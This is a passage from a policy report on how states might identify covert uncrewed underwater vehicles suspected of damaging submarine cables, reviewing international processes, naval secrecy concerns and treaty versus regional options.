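Governments have also set up inquiries for single incidents at sea. In 1904, Russian warships fired on British trawlers in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of admirals from five countries found that no torpedo boats were there, and Russia paid £66,000. Britain and Denmark appointed a smaller commission in 1961, after a Danish frigate fired on the Scottish trawler Red Crusader. Both inquiries worked because the governments agreed on whose ships were involved and disputed only what had happened. A state that denied owning a UUV would have no reason to join such an inquiry, but a state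 that admitted owning it and blamed faulty software might.

### Where current processes stand

None of the main international processes under way in late 2026 would require a covert UUV to identify itself.

The IMO adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code keeps the master responsible for a ship even when the master is not aboard, which would be a useful principle for UUVs. But the code is for surface ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard describes it as covering cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Even the Orca, the US Navy's very large UUV, is far smaller. The advanced draft discussed in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) also excludes warships. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would enter into force in 2032.

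The International Law Association's committee on submarine cables and pipelines finished its work in June 2026. Its final report discusses underwater vehicles both as a means of monitoring cables and as a means of damaging them, but its conclusions on boarding and arrest mostly leave out warships and other government ships with immunity. The earlier *Third Interim Report of the ILA Committee on Submarine Cables and Pipelines* (2024) noted that lawyers disagree about whether underwater vehicles have immunity at all. The final report came out before the Helsinki Court of Appeal revived the Eagle S case, so its account of that case is out of date. It is also a statement by experts, which no state has to follow.

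The advisory body on submarine cables set up by the ITU and the cable industry approved its final report on 10 July, according to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026). The 175 experts involved concentrated on faster repairs, better monitoring and more varied routes. The main risks in the ITU summary are fishing, anchoring, natural hazards and congestion. The experts also called for better reporting of cable incidents, which could help investigators indirectly by making unusual faults easier to recognise.

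The European Union adopted an action plan on cable security in February 2025 and has since added a toolbox of protective measures. According to the International Law Association, the plan improves surveillance by building on member states' existing systems. Better surveillance may help them detect a UUV, but it places no obligation on the vehicle's owner.

The newest agreement is a set of voluntary defence guidelines endorsed on 30 May 2026 by 17 countries, including Singapore, the Philippines, Britain, France and Finland. *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2026) acknowledges that attribution is difficult outside territorial waters and encourages the countries to share information and exchange points of contact. It mentions that armed forces could contribute uncrewed underwater vessels to surveillance. The guidelines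 do not require countries to identify vehicles, and the United States, China and Russia are not among the 17 that endorsed them.

### Why navies resist

Navies use UUVs to map the seabed, look for mines and follow submarines, and much of this work depends on secrecy. A register would show how many vehicles a navy had. Acoustic identification would reveal their positions, and advance notice would let a rival know when to hide its submarines. Western navies, including those in the AUKUS project, have as much to lose from these measures as Russia's.

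Governments also worry about setting precedents. A British parliamentary committee suggested using the law of piracy against cable saboteurs, but the government rejected the idea in December 2025, warning against legal positions that "could be used to our detriment by other States". A rule that let Finland inspect any unidentified UUV in its EEZ would also let China inspect American ones in the South China Sea.

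Navies accept some limits when safety is at stake. In 1972, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea. Among other things, it required their ships to signal when exercising with submerged submarines nearby. Neither side had to reveal where its submarines were at other times. An agreement on UUVs could be limited in a similar way, applying only within a short distance of charted cables and pipelines, where a navy has less need for secrecy and can do more damage by accident.

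Immunity could give navies an incentive to identify their vehicles, since they want lost ones back, as the United States did when China seized its glider in 2016. One option, original to this report, is for states to agree to respect a UUV's immunity only if the owner claims it within, say, seven days of a public notice that it has been found. A navy that claimed its vehicle in time would get it back, and investigators could open an unclaimed one after the deadline without having to return it. Nobody would have to reveal a mission in advance, so this seems more achievable than a register of military UUVs.

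### A global treaty or regional arrangements

A global treaty would have clear advantages because ships and UUVs cross regions, manufacturers sell worldwide, and a tracing service with gaps is easy to evade. In a 2025 policy paper for the US Naval War College, Matisek, Langan and colleagues call for a unified, US-led strategy across the Atlantic and the Pacific. However, the states most likely to be accused of sabotage would stay outside such a coalition.

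A treaty that included naval UUVs would take a long time to negotiate and might end up weak. The code for autonomous merchant ships took nearly a decade, although it is voluntary and few governments have secrets to protect in that field. The 1971 seabed treaty was easier because neither superpower much wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, whereas many navies want covert UUVs.

The International Law Association favoured regional cooperation in 2024, because coastal states may object if one country monitors their waters alone. The Baltic is the most promising place to start, because every country on its shores except Russia belongs to both the EU and NATO, and these countries already run joint patrols. They could require notice from their own UUV operators, agree on a common form for sensor reports and refuse port entry to support vessels that kept no launch records. Port inspections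 would also avoid a legal problem with boarding ships at sea. The Association thinks a coastal state generally needs the flag state's consent to board a foreign ship suspected of damaging a data cable in its EEZ.

A Baltic scheme could not force a ship sailing between St Petersburg and the Atlantic to call at a member's port. It would also be hard to copy in the Red Sea, where two rival authorities have claimed control over repairs off Yemen. The South-East Asian countries that endorsed the May guidelines could start with something smaller, such as a shared list of lost research gliders. This would not need a treaty, and fishermen in the region keep finding vehicles that nobody has claimed.
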